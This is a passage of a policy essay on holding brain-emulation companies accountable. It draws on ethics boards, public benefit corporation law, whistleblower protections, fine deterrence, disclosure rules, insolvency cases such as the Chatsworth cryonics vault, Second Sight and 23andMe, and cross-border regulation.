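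In June 2018 DeepMind Health's independent review panel asked whether the company's promises would survive a new chief executive or an order from Alphabet. King (2018) replied for the company in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the reviewers' robust challenges "make us better". Later that year DeepMind announced that the health unit would move to Google, and BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* reported that the panel would be wound up. Huppert says neither team that took over the work adopted anything equivalent.

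Google announced an eight-member council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), with plans for four meetings that year and a report summarising the discussions. The council was to review the company's projects and plans, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019), but the announcement gave it no power to inspect records or block anything. One member soon withdrew. Thousands of employees demanded the removal of another, Kay Coles James, over her views on transgender people and immigrants, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and, as far as the public record shows, before it had reviewed anything.

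Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a 12-member ethics board that could only advise. The board still persuaded the company to leave facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. In 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of drones carrying Tasers. Axon's chief executive then announced a much larger plan, to station such drones in schools and other public places. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) quotes the board's former chair, Barry Friedman, as saying he had begged the chief executive to consult the board first, as its operating principles required.

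Nine members resigned four days after the announcement and explained why in the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022). Axon halted the plan (Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). The resignations may have achieved more than the vote, but each member could resign only once. Axon later bought a company that makes military drones. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that use facial recognition to search for about 7,000 people, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. Axon says the technology has become much more accurate since 2019. Friedman wants Axon to publish the evidence.

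Companies that work with brains already use boards like these. Bexorg has its six ethicists, and Nectome recruited Anders Sandberg to assemble an advisory board, according to STAT's *After ghoulish allegations, a brain-preservation company seeks redemption*. An emulation company that wants a useful board should copy DeepMind Health's, with members on fixed terms, a budget paid in advance and a right to publish. An outside body should choose the members. The company could still ignore the board's advice, but it couldn't hide this, because the board would be free to publish.

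### What public benefit status lets outsiders enforce

Eon Systems calls itself a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company that seeks profit but also names at least one public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI has also converted into one (NYU Law, 2026). Eon Systems' job advertisement *Neuroscience Functional Recording Lead* (2025) describes the company's mission as the "safe and scalable development of brain emulation technology" to empower humanity.

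Many American companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the benefit or is affected by the company. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A donor's widow who owned no shares therefore could not bring such a case, even if the company had treated her husband's brain badly.

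Outsiders may not learn how well the company is promoting its public benefit. The company must report on this to shareholders at least every two years, but it does not have to publish the report or have anyone check it unless its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require it.

Shareholders also have a hard case to win. In July 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against directors of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. The company was short of cash and had accepted a rescue that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25 to 85 percent. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that directors of an ordinary company would have had to seek the best price for shareholders. The court held that this rule does not bind directors who must also balance other interests. Those directors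 are protected if they are informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment could approve their decision. The shareholders had challenged only the directors' search for a better price and did not claim that they had failed to consider students or the public benefit.

Public benefit status therefore gives well-meaning directors some freedom to turn down money. Larkfield's board could spend more on slower, safer mouse runs and defend the choice against an impatient investor, but an outsider could not use that status to make the board do so.

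A company could strengthen the arrangement itself. Delaware defines a public benefit broadly enough to include effects on "entities" and "interests", so Larkfield could probably name the welfare of any human-derived mind it creates as its public benefit. Its certificate could require a public report every year, checked against an outside standard. Larkfield could also give 2 percent of its shares to a donors' association, which could then sue. This would be a modest expense for a company that wants people to trust it with their brains, since the shares would be worth $2 million if Larkfield were worth $100 million.

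### One complaint about Theranos

Employees often know about harm long before shareholders do. Theranos, a Californian company, claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Erika Cheung, who worked in its laboratory, saw quality checks fail and told her managers. She left in 2014, and the following year the company's lawyers threatened to sue her over trade secrets. In September 2015 she wrote to the federal agency that certifies medical laboratories.

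Inspectors visited that autumn. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that problems at the laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy, and in July it announced that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate and bar Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years. Cheung's complaint was not the only cause of the company's collapse, because a newspaper was also investigating. But her complaint went to an agency that could enter the building, understand what it found and shut the laboratory. A Larkfield technician who wanted to report a distressed emulation today would have no such agency to write to.

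In 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, of defrauding investors and acquitted her of the charges concerning patients. A second jury convicted her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, of defrauding both investors and patients. A prosecutor may find it easier to prove that a company lied about money than that it wronged its other victims, even when those victims are living people with medical records.

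Current whistleblower laws have a similar bias. Most protect employees who report a breach of some other law. Hurting an emulation breaks no law, so most of them would not protect an employee who reported it.

| Law | Reports it protects | Would it cover harm to an emulation? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Crimes, breaches of a legal duty, dangers to a person's health and some other wrongs | Only if Larkfield also broke a duty, such as a tissue licence condition |
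| EU whistleblower directive | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including data protection | Only for a related breach, such as misuse of the volunteer's data |
| US Dodd-Frank Act | Breaches of securities law reported to the financial regulator | Only if Larkfield misled investors |
| California Labor Code | Violations of a law or regulation | Only if some other rule applied |
| California's 2025 frontier AI law | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law itself, reported by certain staff of large AI developers | No |
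| US Animal Welfare Act rules | Violations at animal research facilities | No, because software is not an animal under the Act |

The rule in the last row is the best model. It protects a laboratory worker who reports harm to a monkey, even though the monkey has no legal standing and the worker has suffered no injury. An emulation law could use almost the same words. It should cover contractors and cloud suppliers as well as employees. It should also protect anyone who honestly reports a marker of distress, even if experts later decide that the system felt nothing, so that technicians don't have to determine whether a system is conscious before they can safely report harm.

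She would also need to show somebody the evidence. American law already lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official, but only to report a suspected violation of law, which is another reason to create an offence. She should give the regulator logs and readings, not a copy of the emulation.

### Why a large fine may not deter

Assume that a breach would earn a company $10 million, perhaps by getting a product to market a year early, and that regulators detect 5 percent of such breaches. In millions of dollars, the company's expected gain is

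10 − 0.05 × fine

If a company gains $10 million by breaking a rule and has a 5% chance of being caught, it comes out ahead on average unless the fine is at least $200 million. Illinois's AI law caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, so the company's expected fine would be at most $50,000.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed to cancel a $10 million gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | $200 million |
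| 10% | $100 million |
| 25% | $40 million |
| 50% | $20 million |

A start-up can't pay a $200 million fine. If everything Larkfield owned were worth $30 million, no fine could take more than that, and the expected cost of a breach would be at most 5 percent of that $30 million, or $1.5 million. Larkfield would still expect to gain at least $8.5 million. Regulators would have to catch more than a third of breaches before any fine could deter a company of that size.

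Losing its licence can cost a company more than a court would fine it. If Larkfield's licensed work were worth $500 million, a 5 percent chance of losing it would mean an expected loss of $25 million, well above the gain from the breach. The regulator would not have to calculate that gain, and revoking the licence would stop the work. But a company worth $30 million has no more to lose this way than through a fine, and the regulator would have to arrange care for any human emulation before closing the laboratory.

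Personal liability penalizes the people who make the decision. A manager might break a rule for a $500,000 bonus. At the same rate of detection, a fine would have to exceed $10 million to deter her. She probably doesn't have that much, and the company might find a way to reimburse her. But the company can't serve a prison sentence for her or restore her career after a ban. British embryo law already allows prison sentences.

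A company might blame the technician who ran the experiment, so a licence should name someone senior who answers for the whole laboratory. American food and drug law goes further. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem and hadn't. Park was fined $250, but the rule is too harsh to combine with prison. An executive who set up proper checks and was deceived by her staff should have a defence.

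All this assumes that companies weigh the likely penalty against what they gain from a breach. Some breaches will be accidents, and some will come from engineers who are sure the model feels nothing and think the rules are silly. Criminologists have generally found that people respond more to how likely they are to be caught than to how severe the punishment is. If protected informants and better audits raised the detection rate from 5 to 25 percent, the necessary fine would fall to $40 million, and far more companies could pay it.

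### What a company should publish

Donors, journalists and legislators cannot hold a company to account for things they never hear about. Britain publishes yearly figures on animal experiments, including how severely each procedure affected the animal. An emulation company should publish at least as much about its own experiments.

| Subject | What to publish each year | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
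| Runs | Number of runs and copies for each species and type of model, with total hours in the model's own time | Whether the work is growing or moving towards riskier models |
| Incidents | Every automatic pause, disabled safeguard and unapproved run, with its cause and what the company changed | Whether the same fault keeps recurring |
| Refusals by reviewers | Each plan that a committee rejected or sent back, with the reason and any later approval elsewhere | Whether the company looked for a more lenient committee |
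| Audit findings | The auditor's own summary, the records she could not see and the company's reply | Whether the company corrected earlier faults |

The incidents can't be interpreted without the total number of runs. A company with 12 pauses in 4,000 mouse runs has a rate of 0.3 percent, while one with three pauses in 200 runs has a rate of 1.5 percent. The second company may just have more sensitive monitoring, so each report should also state which markers the software checked and how often.

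A yearly report is too slow for serious incidents. If a safeguard fails, the company should tell the regulator and the emulation's advocate within a day, and publish a short account within a month. As with audits, it could keep its methods secret but not the failure. A human emulation's representative should read the account before publication.

Honest companies will look worse than secretive ones at first. DeepMind Health's reviewers found that when they disclosed small faults, journalists sometimes treated these as signs of larger hidden ones. A regulator can reduce this disadvantage by requiring every company to report in the same form. It could also waive the fine for an accidental breach that a company reports promptly, as American aviation authorities often do for pilots who report their own mistakes within ten days. The waiver should not cover deliberate or repeated breaches. The senior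 person named on the licence should sign the report, so that she is personally accountable if she knows it is false.

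## What happens when a company fails, is sold or moves abroad?

Fines, licences and yearly reports work only on a company that is still in business and in the country. If Larkfield runs out of money, somebody has to decide what happens to the engineer's brain, the scans and any emulation on its computers, but bankruptcy law exists mainly to pay creditors. No company has yet gone bankrupt with a human emulation to sell, but companies have failed, or nearly failed, while responsible for frozen bodies, eye implants and genetic data.

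### The vault at Chatsworth

The Cryonics Society of California froze people after death in the hope that future doctors could revive them. Its head, Robert Nelson, kept the bodies in capsules that needed regular refills of liquid nitrogen. In 1970 he began storing them in an underground vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, a suburb of Los Angeles. He relied on the relatives of the dead to keep paying.

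According to Perry (1992), writing for a cryonics magazine, Nelson said he maintained one capsule of four bodies for a year and a half after the relatives' money stopped. He then seems to have quietly let it thaw. Around 1974, a second capsule, of three bodies, turned out to have been without nitrogen for a long time. Perry counts nine people who had thawed at the site by 1979, while Time's *The Rip Van Winkle Wrinkle* puts the number at "eight or so".

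Relatives sued Nelson and Joseph Klockgether, the mortician who had helped him. The families of three of the dead had paid $31,294 between them, according to Time. A court found Nelson liable for fraud and both men liable for intentionally causing emotional distress, and awarded nearly $1 million. Klockgether's insurance paid $400,000. Nelson had no insurance and little money, and paid nothing except about $18,000 in legal fees.

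American courts have traditionally refused to treat a corpse as ordinary property, although close relatives can decide how to dispose of it. The case against Nelson was therefore about how he had treated the living. The dead had lost whatever chance of revival they had, but only their families could sue. Cryonics providers in New York avoided such lawsuits by returning bodies to relatives when payments stopped, but this let the relatives who had stopped paying decide whether a client stayed frozen.

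Frozen bodies were lost through poor care as well as lack of money. In New Jersey, a policeman looked after his wife's capsule himself. Somebody damaged it while breaking ice off the lid with a heavy object, and after further failures the two bodies inside decomposed. Mike Darwin, a cryonicist who helped to remove them in 1980, said they were lost "not because of lack of money, but because of lack of sense". Of the 17 freezings that Perry documents up to 1973, only one lasted. He concludes that the people who maintain and finance a frozen body should themselves be signed up to be frozen, because they would then have a personal reason to take care.

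Later companies took the money in advance. In 1990 the cryonics provider Alcor charged $100,000 to freeze a whole body, and clients usually paid by signing over a life insurance policy (Los Angeles Times, 1990). According to Alcor's own account, *Big California Legal Victory Affirming the Right to Be Cryopreserved*, it also won a California ruling that anatomical gift law applies to cryonics. Clients can therefore donate their bodies to the company and depend less on their relatives.

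### Eye implants without a maker

Second Sight made the Argus II, an implant that gave blind people a crude form of vision by turning images into electrical pulses. The FDA approved it in 2013, and more than 350 people received one, according to Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants*. The company had promised them support and technical upgrades. Second Sight began to phase out the implant in 2019 and then nearly collapsed, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, which cites an IEEE Spectrum investigation. Ross Doerr, a patient, said in Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes* that the company contacted none of its patients after its financial difficulties in 2020.

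These implants can fail without warning. According to IEEE Spectrum's account, reprinted by Science Friday, Barbara Campbell was changing trains in the New York subway when hers beeped and shut down. She lost the patches of light and dark she had relied on for four years. After the company withdrew support, anyone whose implant broke could lose that vision for good. A failed implant can also interfere with an MRI scan, and removing it may be painful or expensive.

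Second Sight's patients had its implants in their eyes, but the company controlled the designs and software needed to maintain them. FDA approval lets a company sell a device but does not oblige it to stay in business. When Second Sight planned a merger with a maker of drug implants, its shareholders had a say in the deal, but its patients could do little except complain to journalists. A running emulation would depend on its maker even more, because the company's failure could end everything the emulation experiences.

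### The sale of 23andMe

The genetic testing company 23andMe had about 13 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Hackers had obtained the personal data of about 7 million customers in 2023, and the resulting legal claims were probably the company's largest financial burden. The ruling on its sale, *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri), is the fullest account of how a court weighs a bankrupt company's promises about intimate data.

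23andMe had repeatedly told customers that they controlled their genetic information, but since 2007 its privacy statement had also said that it might include their data in a sale of its assets. Customers had to tick a box saying they had read the statement, but they did not have to open it. Until December 2022, a separate notice for Californians promised in bold type not to sell their personal information.

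The court treated 23andMe's customer data and stored saliva samples as assets. Texas argued that its law gives people a property right in their samples and test results. The judge, Brian Walsh, replied that the company was selling only its own interest in them, so customers would keep whatever rights they had. But he held that customers have to act to exercise those rights, for example by deleting their accounts. About 1.9 million customers had done so since the bankruptcy began. The judge acknowledged that some others could not, because they had lost their passwords or died.

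More than 30 states and the District of Columbia at first objected to the sale of 23andMe's customer data. A court-appointed privacy ombudsman, the law professor Neil Richards, recommended asking every customer for separate consent. He was responding partly to worried messages from customers, according to The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data*. As a fallback, he suggested letting the buyer hold the data but not use it until the customer agreed.

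The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a bid of $256 million. A non-profit run by Anne Wojcicki, a co-founder of 23andMe, then offered $305 million. She promised to keep the privacy policy and to offer jobs to all the staff. Most of the states then dropped their opposition, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah did not.

Those five states require a testing company to get customers' express consent before transferring their genetic data to another party. 23andMe avoided this requirement by moving the data into a new subsidiary and then selling the subsidiary. The judge held that moving the data was not a transfer to an outsider, and that the states' laws did not address the sale of the subsidiary. He also thought that requiring consent would achieve little, because the company could reach the same result through a formal reorganisation, at a cost of perhaps $20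 million and without the buyer's extra privacy commitments. In July an appeals court refused California's emergency request to halt the sale, according to *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*, by the company's lawyers at Paul, Weiss.

*The 23andMe Court Got It Right; Is that Wrong?* (2025), a post on the bankruptcy law blog Credit Slips, argues that the judge who approved the sale of 23andMe applied the law correctly, but that the law itself is "a textual mess". *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe* (Ruwitch, 2025) reports that the judge called the sale of genetic data "a scary proposition", but lawmakers had not banned it. Customers were fortunate that the highest bidder was a founder who planned to run the same business. In *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy*, Ram, Prince and colleagues (2025) expect more sales of genetic data.

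The judge rejected 23andMe's argument that bankruptcy law overrode state privacy laws as long as the company's own policy allowed a sale. The ruling pointed out that a bankrupt company still has to obey laws on selling firearms or human organs. Another court could disagree, but a state that restricted the sale of emulations would have a good argument that the restriction still applies in bankruptcy.

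### If the asset could be copied and run

A brain scan doesn't thaw as frozen tissue does, but a careless owner could still lose it, since a cloud provider may delete files when nobody pays the bill. Keeping a second copy would prevent that. The greater danger with an emulation is that somebody buys it and uses it.

Suppose Larkfield fails while the translator's emulation is paused on its servers. A charity offers $1 million and promises to run one copy in decent conditions. A translation firm offers $20 million because it plans to run a thousand copies. An official who sells a bankrupt company's assets is supposed to raise money for its creditors, and they would gain most from selling to the buyer who would work the emulation hardest. In the 23andMe case, many of the creditors were customers whose data had leaked, so they had an interest in protecting the data as well as in getting a high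 price. Larkfield's creditors might be its landlord and its electricity supplier, with only a financial interest in the sale.

A paused emulation also cannot object. 23andMe's customers had months of publicity and could delete their data, but the translator's emulation would not know about the sale. Somebody could wake it to ask whether it objected, but only if there was money to keep it running afterwards.

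A court would struggle to undo a bad sale. American law protects a completed bankruptcy sale to a buyer who acted in good faith, unless objectors get a court to pause the sale before it closes. Even if a court ordered the translation firm to return the emulation, the firm could keep a copy. Employees who lost their jobs might have copies too. An emulation's representative therefore needs notice of a sale as soon as anyone proposes it, and the right to appear in court before it closes.

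### Planning for insolvency

Larkfield could put money for an emulation's care into a trust, which keeps it out of the creditors' reach. To pay a fixed cost indefinitely, the trust needs

fund = yearly cost ÷ yearly return after inflation

If storing a paused emulation safely costs $2,000 a year and the trust earns 2 percent after inflation, the trust needs $100,000. If running the emulation costs $200,000 a year, the trust needs $10 million, or twice that if it earns only 1 percent. These costs are invented, but they show why promising to store an emulation is much cheaper than promising to keep it running. A trust also avoids the weakness at Chatsworth, where storage depended on relatives who could stop paying at any time.

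Somebody must also be responsible for using the money. Darwin, the cryonicist who worked on the New Jersey capsule, has estimated that about 1.1 percent of businesses last more than a century. If the risk is the same every year, about 4.4 percent fail annually, because 0.956¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.011. If there were always a named successor and nine out of ten handovers went well, only 0.44 percent of custodians would fail each year without a replacement, and the chance of unbroken care for a century would rise to 0.9956¹⁰⁰, or about 64 percent. The successor should agree in writing beforehand, hold an up-to-date encrypted copy and practise restoring it. It should also be a different kind of organisation, since two start-ups with the same investors could fail at the same time.

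Darwin adds that many long-lived companies survived only through takeovers and a complete change of business. A custodian can therefore survive but stop keeping its promises, so there must also be limits on sale. The law should cover sales of the company as well as transfers of an emulation, because restricting only transfers would leave the gap that 23andMe used. A regulator could require every new owner to apply for a licence before taking control.

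A donor could also keep ownership of her scan through a trust and license it to the company. This should be safer than relying on the company's policy, because a bankrupt company generally cannot sell more than it owned. In the 23andMe case, the court looked only at the formal privacy policy in force on the day of the bankruptcy filing. A company in trouble could loosen such a policy the week before filing, which the law scholar Christopher Bradley has called "an invitation for mischief".

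The choice between storage and deletion also has to be made before the crisis, because a liquidator with a week's money left will choose whichever is cheaper. The right choice depends on what the company holds.

| What the company holds | Sensible default if it fails |
|---|---|
| A preserved brain | The donor's written choice between a named custodian and burial or cremation |
| A scan that nobody has run | Deletion, unless the donor chose storage |
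| A mouse emulation | Deletion, after keeping any records of distress |
| A human emulation that has run | A pause and transfer to the custodian, with a fixed date for restarting it or for a court to hear its representative |

Deletion is a reasonable default for an unused scan because a donor who agreed to one company's research may not want a stranger to have it. The ombudsman in the 23andMe case similarly proposed that a customer's consent to research end at her death unless she had actively chosen to donate her data.

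If no custodian will take a human emulation, the court may have to choose between selling it to a bad buyer and deleting it. Licence holders could pay a levy to fund a custodian of last resort. British travel companies already pay into a similar fund, which brings holidaymakers home if their travel company collapses while they are abroad.

### What a country can still control

A solvent company can escape national rules by moving abroad, as Halford did when he took his vaccine trial to St Kitts, but an emulation company needs some things that it can't carry on a laptop.

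| Input | What a government can do | How a company can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Donated brains and tissue | License the banks and stop exports for banned uses | Find foreign donors, or grow a cell line it already has |
| Scanning facilities | License them and require proof of consent for each brain | Scan abroad, or take existing scans with it |
| Computing | Make cloud providers check licences | Rent abroad, or buy a few processors |
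| Investors | Bar residents from funding unlicensed work | Raise money elsewhere |
| Insurers | Require cover, and forbid insurers to cover unlicensed runs | Operate without insurance |
| Journals | Make funders insist that papers show proof of approval | Keep the results secret |

A government has the most control over the tissue and scanning stages, because they are physical and come first. Somebody has to obtain a brain, preserve it and scan it with expensive microscopes. The raw images are also bulky, and those of one cubic millimetre of human cortex filled about 1.4 petabytes. A finished model takes up far less space, and once it exists, the country where the donor died may have little control over it.

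The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants tissue banks to refuse foreign requests that would breach British law or accepted ethical standards, partly because it heard concerns about countries where animal welfare standards are lower or unknown. Banks may feel unable to justify refusing such requests now. The recommendation would support a cautious bank, but the bank has to rely on the applicant's stated plans. It would also help little with emulation, because British law does not forbid running an emulation and there are no accepted standards to breach. A bank could address both problems by using a contract that forbids emulation without fresh permission and requires later recipients to accept the same term.

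Governments have begun to control computing and investment across borders for reasons unrelated to brain emulation. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China and, since January 2025, some American investment in Chinese AI. Such rules suit projects that need thousands of processors. They would do little to control mouse emulation if Schons is right that the simplest kind could run on about 20.

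At Chatsworth, most of the award went unpaid because Nelson had no insurance. A country could protect donors' families by making insurance a condition of a licence, which would also give insurers a financial reason to inspect laboratories. Journals have less influence over companies, which often prefer secrecy to publication.

### Proposals for international oversight

In a November 2025 article in Science on neural organoids and assembloids, Sergiu Pașca, Hank Greely and 15 co-authors asked for "a continuing international process to watch, and to guide, the progress of this field". Much of the research involves laboratories in several countries, so they argued that more centralised oversight would make it easier to notice and respond to ethically important results. They also wanted guidance specific to the field that could keep up with the science, and a shared effort to find out what the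 public thinks.

That month more than 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and others met at Asilomar, the site of the 1975 meeting on genetic engineering. The organisers' report came out the following year. Collins summarises it in *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research*, written for the Stanford institute that helped to fund the meeting. Participants broadly felt that fixed prohibitions could delay treatments while the science was moving so fast. They preferred a system that would flag new experiments that caused concern.

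The report proposes an international but decentralised effort that respects cultural differences. This is looser than the centralised oversight in the Science article. The effort would monitor publications for new ethical problems, regularly bring scientists and the public together, and train university review boards. A multi-year plan includes a prototype for reporting concerns.

Neither proposal would bind a company by itself. Collins describes journals, funders, professional societies and patients as partners in writing guidelines, and mentions no legal power. A journal could refuse a paper and a funder could withhold a grant, but Larkfield does not need to publish or receive grants. It could also avoid notice by not publishing, since the monitoring would rely largely on publications. The precautions agreed at Asilomar in 1975 did not bind private laboratories either, until places such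 as Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them law.

The process could still make later laws easier to write. If laboratories in ten countries reported the same signs of distress in the same form, ten legislatures could adopt one definition, and a company would gain less by moving between them. Both proposals concern living tissue, and emulation has no equivalent process. Whoever builds the reporting system could include brain models with little extra work, because the question of what should be reported is much the same.

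### Do strict rules only export the work?

Opponents of national controls argue that a ban only moves an experiment to a country with weaker rules. Nobody protects the subject there, they say, and the country with the ban loses the jobs and the knowledge. Stem cell research is the best available test of this argument, because countries adopted very different rules for it at about the same time.

German law supports the argument. It bans creating embryos for research but allows researchers to import cell lines created abroad before a cut-off date. In 2008, after scientists complained that these older lines were inferior, legislators moved the date from January 2002 to May 2007. German researchers therefore benefited from work abroad that would have been a crime at home.

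Evidence from the United States is more mixed. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell scientist in San Francisco, moved to Cambridge in England in 2001, the year the federal government restricted its funding for stem cell research. The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern later estimated that American research in the field fell 35 to 40 percent below expected levels, with most of the gap arising between 2001 and 2003. The field then recovered, helped by elite universities and collaboration with foreign scientists. In 2004, California voters also approved $3 billion for stem cell research, which gave some of the work a new source of money inside the country.

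Pedersen moved to Britain, where the licensing system was strict but allowed the research, and the government funded it. His move is only one case, but it suggests that researchers may accept strict supervision if they know what they are allowed to do. A licensing system for mouse emulations might therefore drive away fewer companies than a ban or a long period of uncertainty.

Restrictions can also change what scientists try to invent. Japan had strict rules on embryonic cells in 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory there turned ordinary mouse cells into stem cells. Human ones followed in 2007. Yamanaka wanted to avoid using embryos, although nobody can say how much the rules contributed. A limit on whole-brain emulations might similarly encourage companies to test drugs on smaller models that are less likely to feel anything.

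Emulation would be easier to move abroad than stem cell research. Pedersen had to move his home and his laboratory, but Larkfield could run its model on a foreign cloud provider's computers while its staff stayed in England. A law that covers only computers in England would miss this. Parliament could instead make it an offence for a company based in Britain to run an unlicensed emulation anywhere, and for anyone to sell such an emulation's services to British customers. Larkfield could still move its headquarters abroad, but it would lose its British customers.
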